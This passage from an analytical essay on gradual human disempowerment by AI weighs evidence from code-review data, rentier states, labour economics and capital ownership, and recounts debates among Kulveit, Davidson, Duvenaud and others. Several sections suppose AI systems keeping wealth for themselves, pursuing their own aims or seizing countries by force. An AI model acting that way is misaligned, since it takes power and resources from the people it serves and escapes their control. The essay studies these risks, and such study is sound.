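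The interviews give reasons for doubt. Reviewers said that some authors took little responsibility for what their AI tools had written, and that the volume of work left reviewers tired and led to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to help them review did not report less difficulty keeping up. Only about 9% of those invited took part, and people struggling with reviews may have been more likely to respond. Because the survey asked about the burden of reviewing, it also does not show whether reviewers could still block work they rejected.

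Evidence from AI developers is less dramatic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests contained traceable signs of AI authorship. Among pull requests without such signs, the share formally reviewed by another person stayed at roughly 80%. Among those with signs of AI, it was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a fairly small number of prolific people account for it.

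The review rate dropped below 30% for contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many AI agents at once. But their rate was only about 50% at the start of 2024, before such agents were in use, so they already had less review than others. The figures also cover only public code, and the code for a company's most advanced models is usually private.

Some organisations have explicit rules about whether people review code. According to Newman and colleagues, OpenAI and StrongDM have built automated "factories" that develop software with little or no human involvement, and StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of the code. The Debian project, whose volunteers maintain a widely used free operating system, requires human review of every change. Debian does not have to make a profit, so it can probably keep its rule for as long as its volunteers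 are willing to do the reviews. A company that competes with StrongDM might lose customers if it kept human review. To find out whether competitive selection is removing review, researchers would have to follow such companies for years and see whether those that kept it lost customers to those that did not.

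## Why institutions have needed people, and what follows if they stop

A company that no longer has people check its decisions may still sell to people, employ some of them and pay taxes to a government they elected. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people largely because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If so, institutions that stopped needing people could also stop serving them, even if nobody intended harm.

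### Steering an institution and being needed by it

Voting and boycotting a company are forms of *explicit alignment*, in which people steer an institution on purpose. Kulveit and colleagues call the protection people get from being needed *implicit alignment*. In their example, a customer can count on buying a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, whether or not they care about her, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too.

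The fall of Slobodan Milošević, president of Yugoslavia, involved both kinds. In September 2000, he lost an election and tried to force a second round. Miners at Kolubara, whose coal supplied much of Serbia's electricity, went on strike. Police came to break the strike but did not use force when thousands of people arrived at the mine to support the strikers. Within days, Milošević gave up the presidency. The voters had steered the state deliberately, but the result took effect partly because he needed miners and policemen. If machines had dug the coal and guarded the mine, he might have been able to ignore the vote.

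### Tax, force and administration

A government funded by taxes on people's work gains when they are healthy, skilled and employed, so it has a selfish reason to pay for schools. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems did most of the work, the government would tax AI profits instead and would gain much less from educating anyone.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, largely agrees with the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* but doubts that taxes are so important. He cites Mitt Romney's complaint, as a presidential candidate in 2012, that 47% of Americans paid no income tax, though they could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people have leverage mainly because they could refuse to work, or rebel. The example is weaker than it looks, since most of the 47% paid payroll taxes. But he is probably right that no government decides whom to serve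 by checking who paid taxes.

A government that relies on soldiers and police cannot badly mistreat the part of the population from which it recruits them, and any of them may refuse an order. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began. A few people would still have to command and maintain the machines, but a ruler can keep a few hundred people loyal much more cheaply than a whole army.

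Officials also use their own judgement when they apply the law. A clerk may accept a late form, and a judge may read a harsh rule narrowly. Officials have also used this discretion to turn away people they disliked. Governments have good reasons to replace officials with AI systems, which work around the clock and, if the government controls them, do not take bribes or build up a following of their own. Kulveit and colleagues accept that citizens could get better services and less petty corruption as a result. But citizens would lose the chance that somebody inside the state refuses to carry out a cruel policy.

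Explicit alignment could weaken at the same time. Politicians may rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and what existing law means, which would make government harder for voters to understand or criticise. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours that governments might allow citizens only restricted AI systems that would not help them organise an effective protest.

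Tom Davidson, a researcher who reviewed the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks good AI could solve many of these problems. If everyone had an AI system that represented their political interests, citizens might supervise the state far better than they do now. Explicit alignment could then grow stronger while implicit alignment faded. The disagreement is about whether people can keep steering institutions that no longer need them, which no country has yet tried.

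### A small model of bargaining

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have a theory of why rulers share power. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they argue that elites in nineteenth-century Western countries extended the vote to prevent unrest and revolution. We can reduce the core of this reasoning to one comparison. Rulers concede when

chance that refusal succeeds × loss it causes > cost of conceding

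Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, and its people demand schools and pensions that would cost the rulers 20. If the rulers say no, the people can refuse to cooperate, for example through strikes, mutinies or revolts. They have an even chance of success, and if they succeed the rulers lose 60. The rulers' expected loss is 0.5 × 60 = 30, which is more than 20, so they pay for the schools and pensions. If machines then take over most of the work, the rulers would lose only 20 from a successful refusal. Their expected loss falls to 0.5 × 20 = 10, and they no longer have a selfish reason to pay.

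| Situation | Chance of success | Loss | Expected loss | Cost of conceding | Do the rulers concede? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work and the policing | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| Machines do most of the work | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 20 | No |
| Machines do only the policing | 0.2 | 60 | 12 | 20 | No |

In the third row, the rulers need workers as much as ever, but the workers can no longer refuse effectively. Automating the police could therefore be enough to end the concessions long before machines can do most jobs.

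The comparison explains why rulers would pay people, but not why they would give them the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that they do so because people cannot trust a promise of future payments. Suppose people can organise a revolt only one year in five. The rulers could pay 20 in that year and nothing in the other four, which averages 4 a year. People who expect this may reject the offer, whereas the vote would also give them influence in the years when they cannot revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) issued a correction to their paper, but this example is much simpler than their model and does not depend on its proofs.

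The vote is a reliable promise only if rulers would lose something by abolishing it. If they no longer feared that people would refuse to cooperate, they could cancel elections, or hold them and ignore the results. In an established democracy, they would still have to overcome existing courts, parties and habits, and they might have to do so while they still needed many people.

Unemployment could also make people more willing to resist. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, argue that the poor are more likely to threaten revolution when they have less to lose, as in a recession. People without jobs would have no wages to lose. Automation might therefore make revolts more common but less likely to succeed.

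### When conceding becomes cheap

Automation might also make the country much richer. Suppose output rises fiftyfold, from 100 to 5,000, while the schools and pensions still cost 20. Their share of output falls from 20% to 0.4%. With machines doing most of the work, the rulers expected to lose 10 by refusing to fund them, so conceding cost 10 more than refusing. That difference is now 0.2% of output, so rulers who care about people even slightly would pay it. Competition between states would hardly prevent them, because a rival that saved the money would grow only a little faster.

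Foreign aid suggests that goodwill on this scale exists. The OECD reports that its main group of donor governments gave about 0.33% of their national income in aid in 2024, mostly to countries whose people could neither vote for them nor strike against them. But some of this aid served the donors' own strategic interests, and several large donors made deep cuts the following year. People who depended on goodwill alone would have little protection against similar cuts.

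The cost could also rise above 20 if AI companies bid up the price of the land and energy needed to feed and house people. Duvenaud suggests that a society might come to see this spending as wasteful, because the same resources could run perhaps millions of virtual beings that seem more deserving. The argument from growth also assumes that some ruler can be generous. If competition has left nobody in charge, it is less clear whose goodwill would matter.

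Growth makes pensions cheap, but rulers who let the people's vote decide how the country uses all 5,000 units give up as large a share of their control as they would have when there were only 100. Rose Hadshar, another researcher, described the likely compromise to 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, the candidate who promises the nicest benefits wins, and voters are content because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of people decide on foreign policy and investment. The argument from growth is therefore fairly strong against absolute disempowerment but weak against relative disempowerment.

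### Whether rulers gave way because they needed people

The best-known historical support for the argument comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly's "Coercion, Capital, and European States" (1990), which compares how European states developed over a thousand years. As wars became larger and more expensive, rulers needed more money and men and had to bargain with whoever could supply them. Townspeople gained assemblies that could approve taxes, and much later whole populations gained public services and political rights.

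But Tilly also described states that took what they needed by force. The Russian tsars bound peasants to landlords and conscripted them into the army for decades at a time. The Black Death made workers scarce all over Europe. In England wages rose and serfdom faded, but in much of eastern Europe landlords imposed a harsher serfdom over the following centuries. In 1970, the economist Evsey Domar pointed out that scarce labour gives landowners a stronger motive to tie workers down. So being needed protects people only if they can also refuse. In the model, a Russian serf could cause a large loss by refusing, but had almost no chance of refusing successfully.

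Research on conscription comes closer to testing what happens when technology changes how many people a state needs. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) collected data on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that accurate long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth. Scheve and Stasavage had already found that countries that fought in the First World War raised their top income tax rates much more than countries that stayed out. Governments that conscripted the poor apparently came under pressure to make the rich contribute too.

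The evidence on the vote itself is more mixed. In "Forged Through Fire" (2016), the political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth argue that rulers granted political rights when they needed huge numbers of ordinary men to fight. Sweden fits their argument well. It introduced general conscription in 1901 and passed a reform giving most men the vote in 1909, after a campaign with the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote". But Prussia had conscription from 1814 and still weighted votes by tax payments until 1918, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers.

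Since then, most great powers have stopped relying on mass armies, and their citizens have kept the vote. The United States ended the draft in 1973 without any serious move to take the vote from the young men it no longer called up. This is mildly reassuring because it shows a right can outlast one of the needs that helped create it. But the American government still needed those men as workers and taxpayers, so the example does not show what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens for anything.

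There is better statistical evidence that the threat of revolt can win concessions. Aidt and Franck (2015) studied the English riots of 1830–31, in which farm labourers smashed threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. Constituencies closer to the riots were more likely to elect politicians who supported parliamentary reform, which followed in 1832. People who had lost work to machines frightened the political class into a concession. But the new law gave the vote mainly to better-off householders, and hardly any of the labourers benefited.

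The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that most of the expansion of primary education happened before countries became democratic, which fits the idea that rulers provide public services for reasons other than winning votes. But she thinks these rulers mainly wanted obedient subjects, so a state that needs people may invest in them to control them better.

### States that live on oil

A *rentier state* lives largely on payments for a resource such as oil, rather than on its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as a precedent, and Drago and Laine (2025) base their theory in *The Intelligence Curse* on them.

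Drago and Laine expect companies to replace their staff from the bottom up, first by no longer hiring beginners, then by dismissing junior employees and finally by doing without managers. Governments would come to rely on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that companies and governments would then lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, as happens in the worst-run oil states. Parents might still want human teachers, but nobody with money would gain by funding the schools. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be worse than that of oil because AI will not run out, and because it could also replace the officials and soldiers whom an oil state still needs.

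As a warning sign, they also suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on companies. In 2022, that share averaged 11.5% across the member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the share from company taxes approached those levels, they write, we would know that the curse was taking hold.

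Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other factors. He proposed that oil money lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that such countries differ in many ways besides oil. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. They found no general tendency for this to happen, and some results suggested the opposite. Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and argued that the effect depends on the period. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s.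 From about 1980, oil wealth seemed to make dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

If Andersen and Ross are right, whether a country has oil matters less than whether its government collects the money. The comparison with AI would then depend on who receives the profits. Oil also seems to hinder democracy mainly by keeping existing autocracies in power. A study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

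Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently two autocracies can use similar wealth. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970, and both later earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

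Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by how much rulers feared revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion. Neither he nor Equatorial Guinea's ruler needed a skilled workforce to sell oil. This fits the bargaining model, in which the chance of successful refusal matters as much as the loss. It also counts against the reply from growth, because Equatorial Guinea's ruling circle did not spend the small part of its oil income that could have saved thousands of children.

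A state can have a great deal of oil money and still serve its people well, as Norway does with an oil fund of more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine attribute this to a stable democracy and an honest civil service, which Norway had before it found oil, and they doubt that many countries could copy it. In a comment on *The Intelligence Curse*, Simon Lermen rejected the comparison between Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo because the two countries differ in too many other ways. He thinks those who tell the usual story have never shown that good institutions alone made the difference.

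Norway is also limited evidence about AI for either side. Oil reduced the state's need for its people but did not come close to ending it. Most working-age Norwegians have jobs, and the state still depends on their taxes and on the teachers, nurses and soldiers among them.

Lermen also objects that the scenario seems to require AI to stop improving after it can do every job but before it is dangerous in itself. Davidson accepts that states would lose their incentive to serve citizens whose work has no value, but he expects power to pass to a few officials, executives and owners. He sees no good reason why these people would lose power too if their AI systems were loyal, and he guesses that everyone losing power this way is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power. The two outcomes could feel much the same to most citizens.

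### Pensioners, children and people who will never work

Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners and young children, few of whom do any paid work. This seems to contradict the claim that institutions serve people because they need them.

Pensioners and children, however, have ties to people who are needed. Pensioners vote, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw them. Children will be workers later, and their parents are workers now. A government that closed the schools would quickly face complaints from employers as well as parents. These cases show that individuals can be looked after without being useful, but they don't show that a whole population could stop being useful and keep its position.

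Adults with severe lifelong disabilities are a better test, because many of them will never work and some cannot vote. Most rich countries now pay for their care, largely because their relatives insist on it and other people think it right. Yet for much of the twentieth century, many people with such disabilities lived in institutions notorious for neglect, in countries that could have afforded better. Goodwill existed, but it had little effect until families and campaigners organised.

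If nearly everybody stopped being needed, people would no longer have relatives with bargaining power to speak for them. But those who weren't needed would be the overwhelming majority of voters, which disabled people never were. Duvenaud thinks this majority could make governments less willing to listen. If people's only income were a payment from the state, many might campaign full-time for a larger one, which would give the government a reason to reduce their influence.

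### Wages and jobs so far

Institutions still need many people. Kulveit and colleagues write that the share of American national income paid for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century, but other measures have fallen. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for nonfarm businesses fell from above 60% around 2000 to about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The International Labour Organization put the worldwide share at 52.4% in 2024, down 1.6 percentage points in twenty years.

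The American decline is so far poor evidence that AI is making workers unnecessary, because most of it came before companies had language models. Economists have blamed it on older kinds of automation, foreign competition and the growth of a few very profitable companies, and part of it depends on how statisticians count the income of the self-employed.

Labour's share of national income is also an imperfect guide to bargaining power. The Kolubara miners earned a tiny part of Serbia's income, but they could cut off much of its electricity. Workers could receive a small share of a very rich economy and still be able to stop it, as long as machines could not take over the few jobs that remained. Workers who were easy to replace could have little bargaining power even if they received a large share.

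Young people in jobs that AI can partly do are the most likely to show an early effect. In "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from a large American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected each employer as a whole. Their August 2026 update puts the gap at 19%, but its title begins "No Widespread Displacement". The pattern resembles the first stage that Drago and Laine predicted, in which companies stop hiring beginners.

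Other studies have found almost no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Many of the workers used chatbots, often with their employers' encouragement, but the effects on earnings and hours were close to zero. The Yale Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT appeared. These results are compatible with the American payroll study, because a fall in hiring among the youngest workers in a few occupations could easily be too small to show up in an average. Both studies also predate the stronger AI systems of late 2026.

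Even if wages hold steady at first, they could collapse later. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which machines take over one task after another until they do all of them. Wages rise for much of this time, because machines make the remaining human work more productive, and then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

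The political reaction might start sooner. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the political scientist Andrew Hall warned of "jobless prosperity", in which huge job losses during an economic boom fuel a populist backlash against AI. Such a backlash would be most likely to succeed while governments still needed most people's work. But if wages followed the path in the model, most people would be doing well during those years and would have the least reason to join it.

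## Formal ownership and effective control

People whose wages collapsed could still be rich if they owned the companies that had stopped needing their work, but ownership might not give them any power over those companies. *Formal control* is the recognised right to decide something, such as the right to vote on a company's directors. Someone has *effective control* if her decisions change what happens. We can test for it by asking whether the outcome would have been different if she had wanted something else.

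A founder who holds 60% of a company's votes normally has both formal ownership and effective control. A teacher whose pension fund owns a few shares in the same company has a claim on a little of its profit, but the fund's managers cast the votes, and she may not know about the shares. A bank that can call in the company's loans may have considerable effective control without owning any of the company.

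### Taxes in the king's name

Kulveit gave an example of the difference in the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson's review of his paper. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. At first the monarch had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. The authority still acts in the king's name, but if he wanted to double the duty on wine, it would not change. Kulveit suggests that institutions could likewise collect income in people's names while those people have very little say in how it is raised or spent.

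The king lives in palaces, partly at public expense, so his position fairly illustrates relative disempowerment. It also shows that a title can outlast the power it once described. But it is not evidence that power can pass to nobody, because the control that monarchs lost went to ministers and members of Parliament, whom voters can remove.

A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power gradually and peacefully. Charles I was executed and James II deposed after each defied Parliament. After France executed Louis XVI, British kings had good reason to agree when Parliament asked for the rest of their powers. The commenter thought the AI equivalent would be a takeover in which AI systems seized some countries by force and other countries then surrendered peacefully. Another commenter pointed out that medieval kings had never had all the power they claimed. Nobles tolerated a king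 because his court settled their disputes, and they could remove him if he became unpopular enough.

The objection seems right about kings, and it exposes a gap in the analogy, because an obedient AI system would not threaten to execute its owner. Large companies are a more peaceful precedent. In 1932, the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that ownership of America's biggest corporations had spread across so many shareholders that managers who owned very little were in charge. As with kings, effective control had passed to other people. But shareholders kept receiving dividends, and since the 1980s hostile takeovers and activist investors have given some of them more influence.

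### The case for living on capital

Davidson concludes that convincing versions of gradual disempowerment need either misaligned AI or a concentration of power among people. He accepts that people will stop earning wages. But some of them, perhaps a small fraction, will still own capital (productive assets such as companies, machines and land), and very capable AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they do, he expects competition to push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because it is quick to build more computers. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people.

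He doesn't see why competition would lead to AI systems owning anything. A person could tell her AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still keep the proceeds. Christiano had made a similar point against Critch's production web scenario.

One commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, companies could never grow, since competition should push their revenue down to their costs. But some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson still thought that AI systems would have little left to save, but he was more interested in the worry that they could blur the line between spending for their owners and spending for themselves. If an AI-run company buys another thousand processors, neither its owner nor a tax inspector may be able to tell whether the purchase is for the owner or for the AI system.

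Retired people often live comfortably on savings, investments and state payments, without doing work that anyone needs. They are far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet few of them fear being robbed by it, because the law protects them. If the law protected everyone's property in the same way, people could trade their land and shares with AI systems much more powerful than themselves. But workers support pensioners partly because they expect to retire too. AI systems would not have that reason to support people, and a law alone might not stop such powerful systems from taking people's property.

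If property rights did hold, poverty would probably not be the problem. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* illustrates this with a scenario in which American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to people abroad. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically all the intellectual work people do.) The billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times, growing about 70,000-fold, for the gift to reach $500,000 for every person on Earth. In an economy that doubled every few months, that would take only a few years.

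### Wages when machines can do the work

People would depend less on capital if they could keep earning good wages. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2018), who argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move into more complex work, but that AI could compete with people in nearly all work that requires thinking.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh treat the outcome as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Let *a* be the yearly rate at which machines take over tasks and *k* the rate at which capital would grow in a fully automated economy. Let σ, which is below 1, measure how easily one task can substitute for another. In the long run, wages grow at the following rates:

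- a / (1 − σ), if a is no more than k × (1 − σ)
- (k − a) / σ, if a is above that but no more than k
- zero, if a is above k

With k at 6% and σ at 0.5, both invented for illustration, the results are:

| Yearly rate of automation | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 3% | 6% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 7% | None |

Faster automation helps workers up to a point, because it puts more capital to use and makes the remaining human work more valuable. Beyond that point it holds wages back, because capital grows too slowly to keep up with automation. In the last row, workers' share of income falls towards zero, but the wage settles at a fixed level. The wage collapse that Kulveit and colleagues describe depends on a more pessimistic assumption, that machines take over the last task by a fixed date.

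Wages have often risen while labour's share of income fell. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, calculate that the fall in labour's share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They estimate that further automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, because labour's share in each is still above the level at which wages are highest. By their reasoning, further automation would lower wages once the share fell below that level.

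Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers a world in which computers can do all economically valuable work. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

hours people spend on it + (computing power used / α)

where α is the computing power needed to replace one hour of a person's work. In the long run, a person therefore earns only what the computing power that could replace her would earn elsewhere. Suppose it would take 10 units of computing power to replace all human workers, and the economy has 10 units. Workers receive half of all income. If computing power grows to 990 units, the same workers receive 1%, even if their pay has not fallen at all.

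Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In his account, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks much of today's work may never be important enough to automate. People could then keep their jobs but would lose bargaining power. If half of all workers went on strike today, the economy would collapse, but in the long run he describes, a strike would hardly slow growth.

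The result depends on machines being able to do every essential task. Moravec's paradox is the observation that robots struggle with things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that machines remain unable to do one essential physical task and that output follows the standard Cobb–Douglas formula, in which physical work has a fixed weight β. Workers then keep a fraction β of all income, however much computing power grows. If β is 0.2, they keep a fifth. They could also bring the economy to a halt, much as the Kolubara miners could have cut off Serbia's electricity.

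### Investments that most people cannot buy

If no such task remains, nearly all income goes to whoever owns the capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, uses the Gini coefficient to describe how unequal that would be. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If wages disappeared and all wealth earned the same return, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

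About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, or owe more than they own. Property, usually a home, makes up roughly half of what the poorer half of Americans own, and it would be of little use to an automated economy. Inequality between countries could also persist. Poor countries have tended to grow faster than rich ones because they could import equipment and make better use of their workers. Trammell and Patel cite Korinek and Stiglitz, who argued in 2021 that this advantage would disappear once machines could replace those workers.

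Kulveit objected that it is hard to invest in the whole of a rapidly changing economy. Davidson answered that AI systems would choose investments for people, much as venture capitalists do now. He thought this could fail only if the systems were badly misaligned.

David Duvenaud, replying for Kulveit, pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. He suggested that this was a mostly unintended result of laws that protect small investors and rules that discourage companies from selling shares to the public. According to Trammell and Patel, private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Ordinary investors still have some indirect access through public companies, such as Microsoft, that own parts of private ones.

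Even a small closed sector can become important quickly. Suppose that widely held assets are worth 90 and grow by 8% a year, while a sector that most people cannot invest in is worth 10 and grows by 25%. The two are equal after t years, when

90 × 1.08^t = 10 × 1.25^t

which gives t = ln 9 / ln(1.25/1.08), or about 15 years.

| Year | Widely held assets | Closed sector | Widely held share of the total |
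|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 15 | 285 | 284 | 50% |
| 30 | 906 | 8,078 | 10% |

After 15 years, the widely held assets have more than tripled, so their owners may feel they are doing well. The gap might not last, because returns could fall as large investors put more money in, or successful companies could start selling shares to the public. Trammell and Patel think AI might make it easier to value secretive companies and to pool small savings. But they point out that in a very unequal world, few companies would bother to list their shares to raise what ordinary people could invest.

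Whether this growth shifts power to a structure depends on who owns the closed sector. If two hundred founders and investors own it and can direct its companies, power has become concentrated in their hands, as Davidson expects. Nobody has effective control if the companies mostly own shares in one another, or if any owner who diverted profits to something she cared about would soon lose the company to a rival. In those cases, power has moved to a structure. If AI systems own the sector and pursue aims of their own, they hold the power. The figures in the table would be the same in every case, so a researcher would also have to find out what happens when an owner gives an order that would cost the company money.

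The exchange under Davidson's review did not settle this. A commenter argued that the legal barriers would keep out AI systems as well as most people, and so concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest. Duvenaud replied that AI systems inside the most successful new companies could copy themselves and build on their advantage very fast. In the final reply, the commenter still did not see why these systems would outpace people with the same access and their own AI help.

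### What happened to the landowners

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares people in an AI economy to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, peacefully in many countries. They should have been in an ideal position to keep it, because they owned most of the capital and dominated politics, and industry needed huge investments.

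Millidge argues that the most valuable capital changed from land to factories and railways, and that most of the growth went to new businesses that existing owners had not invested in. Landowners also missed some of the gains because they did not know what their land was worth to others. A landlord could predict a field's harvest and charge nearly all of the surplus as rent, but he had little idea how much a factory on the same field would earn. Millidge expects AI agents to keep part of what they produce for the same reason.

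Small losses in owners' share of the economy compound. In a simple version of his argument, if existing owners capture 99% of the new wealth in each round of growth, their share falls to 0.99^n after n rounds and drops below half after 69. If they capture only half, their share falls to an eighth after three rounds. He adds that owners usually have little control over the managers of their companies. People might therefore lose effective control long before they lost ownership, even while living far better than they do today.

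Readers of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong disputed its history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families who kept their titles. In 1768, nobles made up 7–8% of Spain's population, and hardly any of their descendants can be living on rents from land. Both readers could be right, because some families can stay rich while their class loses control of the economy.

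A third reader argued that the comparison fails if people can build competitive AI systems strongly aligned with them. In this reader's view, aristocrats would probably have kept up if the share of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them had matched their share of the capital. New founders currently win some wealth from old fortunes, and Trammell and Patel make the related assumption that this will stop once the founders are AI systems that somebody owns.

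So Millidge's argument depends on whether AI agents can keep wealth for themselves. He admits that companies have little direct incentive to build independent agents when they could build obedient ones. He thinks independent agents are more likely to come from mistakes, from hostile people, or from companies giving their AI systems a little more autonomy each year. If he is right, human ownership in general is at risk only if one of these happens on a large scale. Most people's share is at risk much sooner, because ordinary savers, like the landowners, may miss the fastest-growing investments.

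Equally good advice might not close that gap. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents the argument that if everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return and the distribution of wealth stays roughly fixed. Inequality might still rise sharply just before then, as shares in AI companies soared. Trammell and Patel doubt that equally good advice would make returns equal, because some investments have fixed costs that only large investors can afford.

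### Savings without wages

Kulveit also warned that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. He argued that if people live on investments or on taxes paid by AI companies, they depend more on the state continuing to treat them well. Davidson asked why that would be new, since property already depends entirely on the state.

Duvenaud answered that wages limit the damage. A nurse who earns £35,000 a year and loses £70,000 in savings has lost two years' pay, which is terrible but survivable. A pensioner who loses his whole pension may have nothing to live on. In a world without wages, nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position. This seems a good answer to Davidson's question, and that line of discussion ended there. Duvenaud's answer explains why a failure of the state would be more harmful, but not why one would be more likely.

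Davidson had already suggested a way to rely less on repeated government payments. The state could give everyone money raised by taxing AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own incomes, but they would still depend on the state to enforce their ownership and on the rule that stopped them from selling their investments.

### Whom a government's AI would serve

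Kulveit also answered Davidson's doubt that leaders with loyal AI systems could lose power, arguing that the person nominally in charge of a state or a large company is often more its servant than its master. He expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution, with its nominal heads approving whatever the systems propose. If the American government's systems served the president personally instead, the country would be turning from a republic into a dictatorship, and he thinks both the state and its citizens would fight that.

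Davidson asked what would make these systems loyal to the state rather than to the people in office, and why those people wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals. He added that a system loyal to the state ought to pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its citizens. Duvenaud's reply discussed property and culture but didn't address these questions, so Kulveit's claim remains the least developed part of the exchange.

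At least one arrangement lies between the two that Kulveit describes. A civil servant follows a minister's lawful orders and refuses unlawful ones, and an AI system could do the same. The minister would keep effective control as long as she could understand the alternatives. If she saw only the options the system had prepared, she might sign every decision without changing any, like the minister whose payment system could only pay monthly. She could test her control by asking for something the system advised against and seeing whether she got it.

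### Whether the people at the top could lose control too

David Krueger, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thought it quite easy to see how leaders could lose power. They might knowingly accept a bargain that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI systems took over. If enough leaders accepted, the others would have to follow to avoid falling behind in the meantime. Leaders might also fail to cooperate because they had no obvious way to divide the gains.

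Davidson replied that such leaders could hand over to AI systems that represented their interests, so the story seemed to require misalignment. He had suggested that even in the worst case, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, and later take charge of whatever those systems had won. Krueger said his story did not need misalignment, because people already give up long-term interests when circumstances force them to choose. But he said his real objection was that he expects safer systems to perform much worse than less safe ones, so competition would stop people from using aligned AI even if they knew how to build it.

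Davidson could accept nearly all of this and still count it as a case of misaligned AI. Krueger could answer that competition made people choose the misaligned systems. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which cause to name, and it resembles the summary of the production web that Critch accepted, in which both coordination and alignment fail. Kulveit had already said that whether gradual disempowerment could happen with aligned AI depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks it could still happen if an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well, but he agrees that it could not if an aligned system carries out what humanity would want after long reflection. Davidson said that even the weaker kind of alignment would leave him much less worried.

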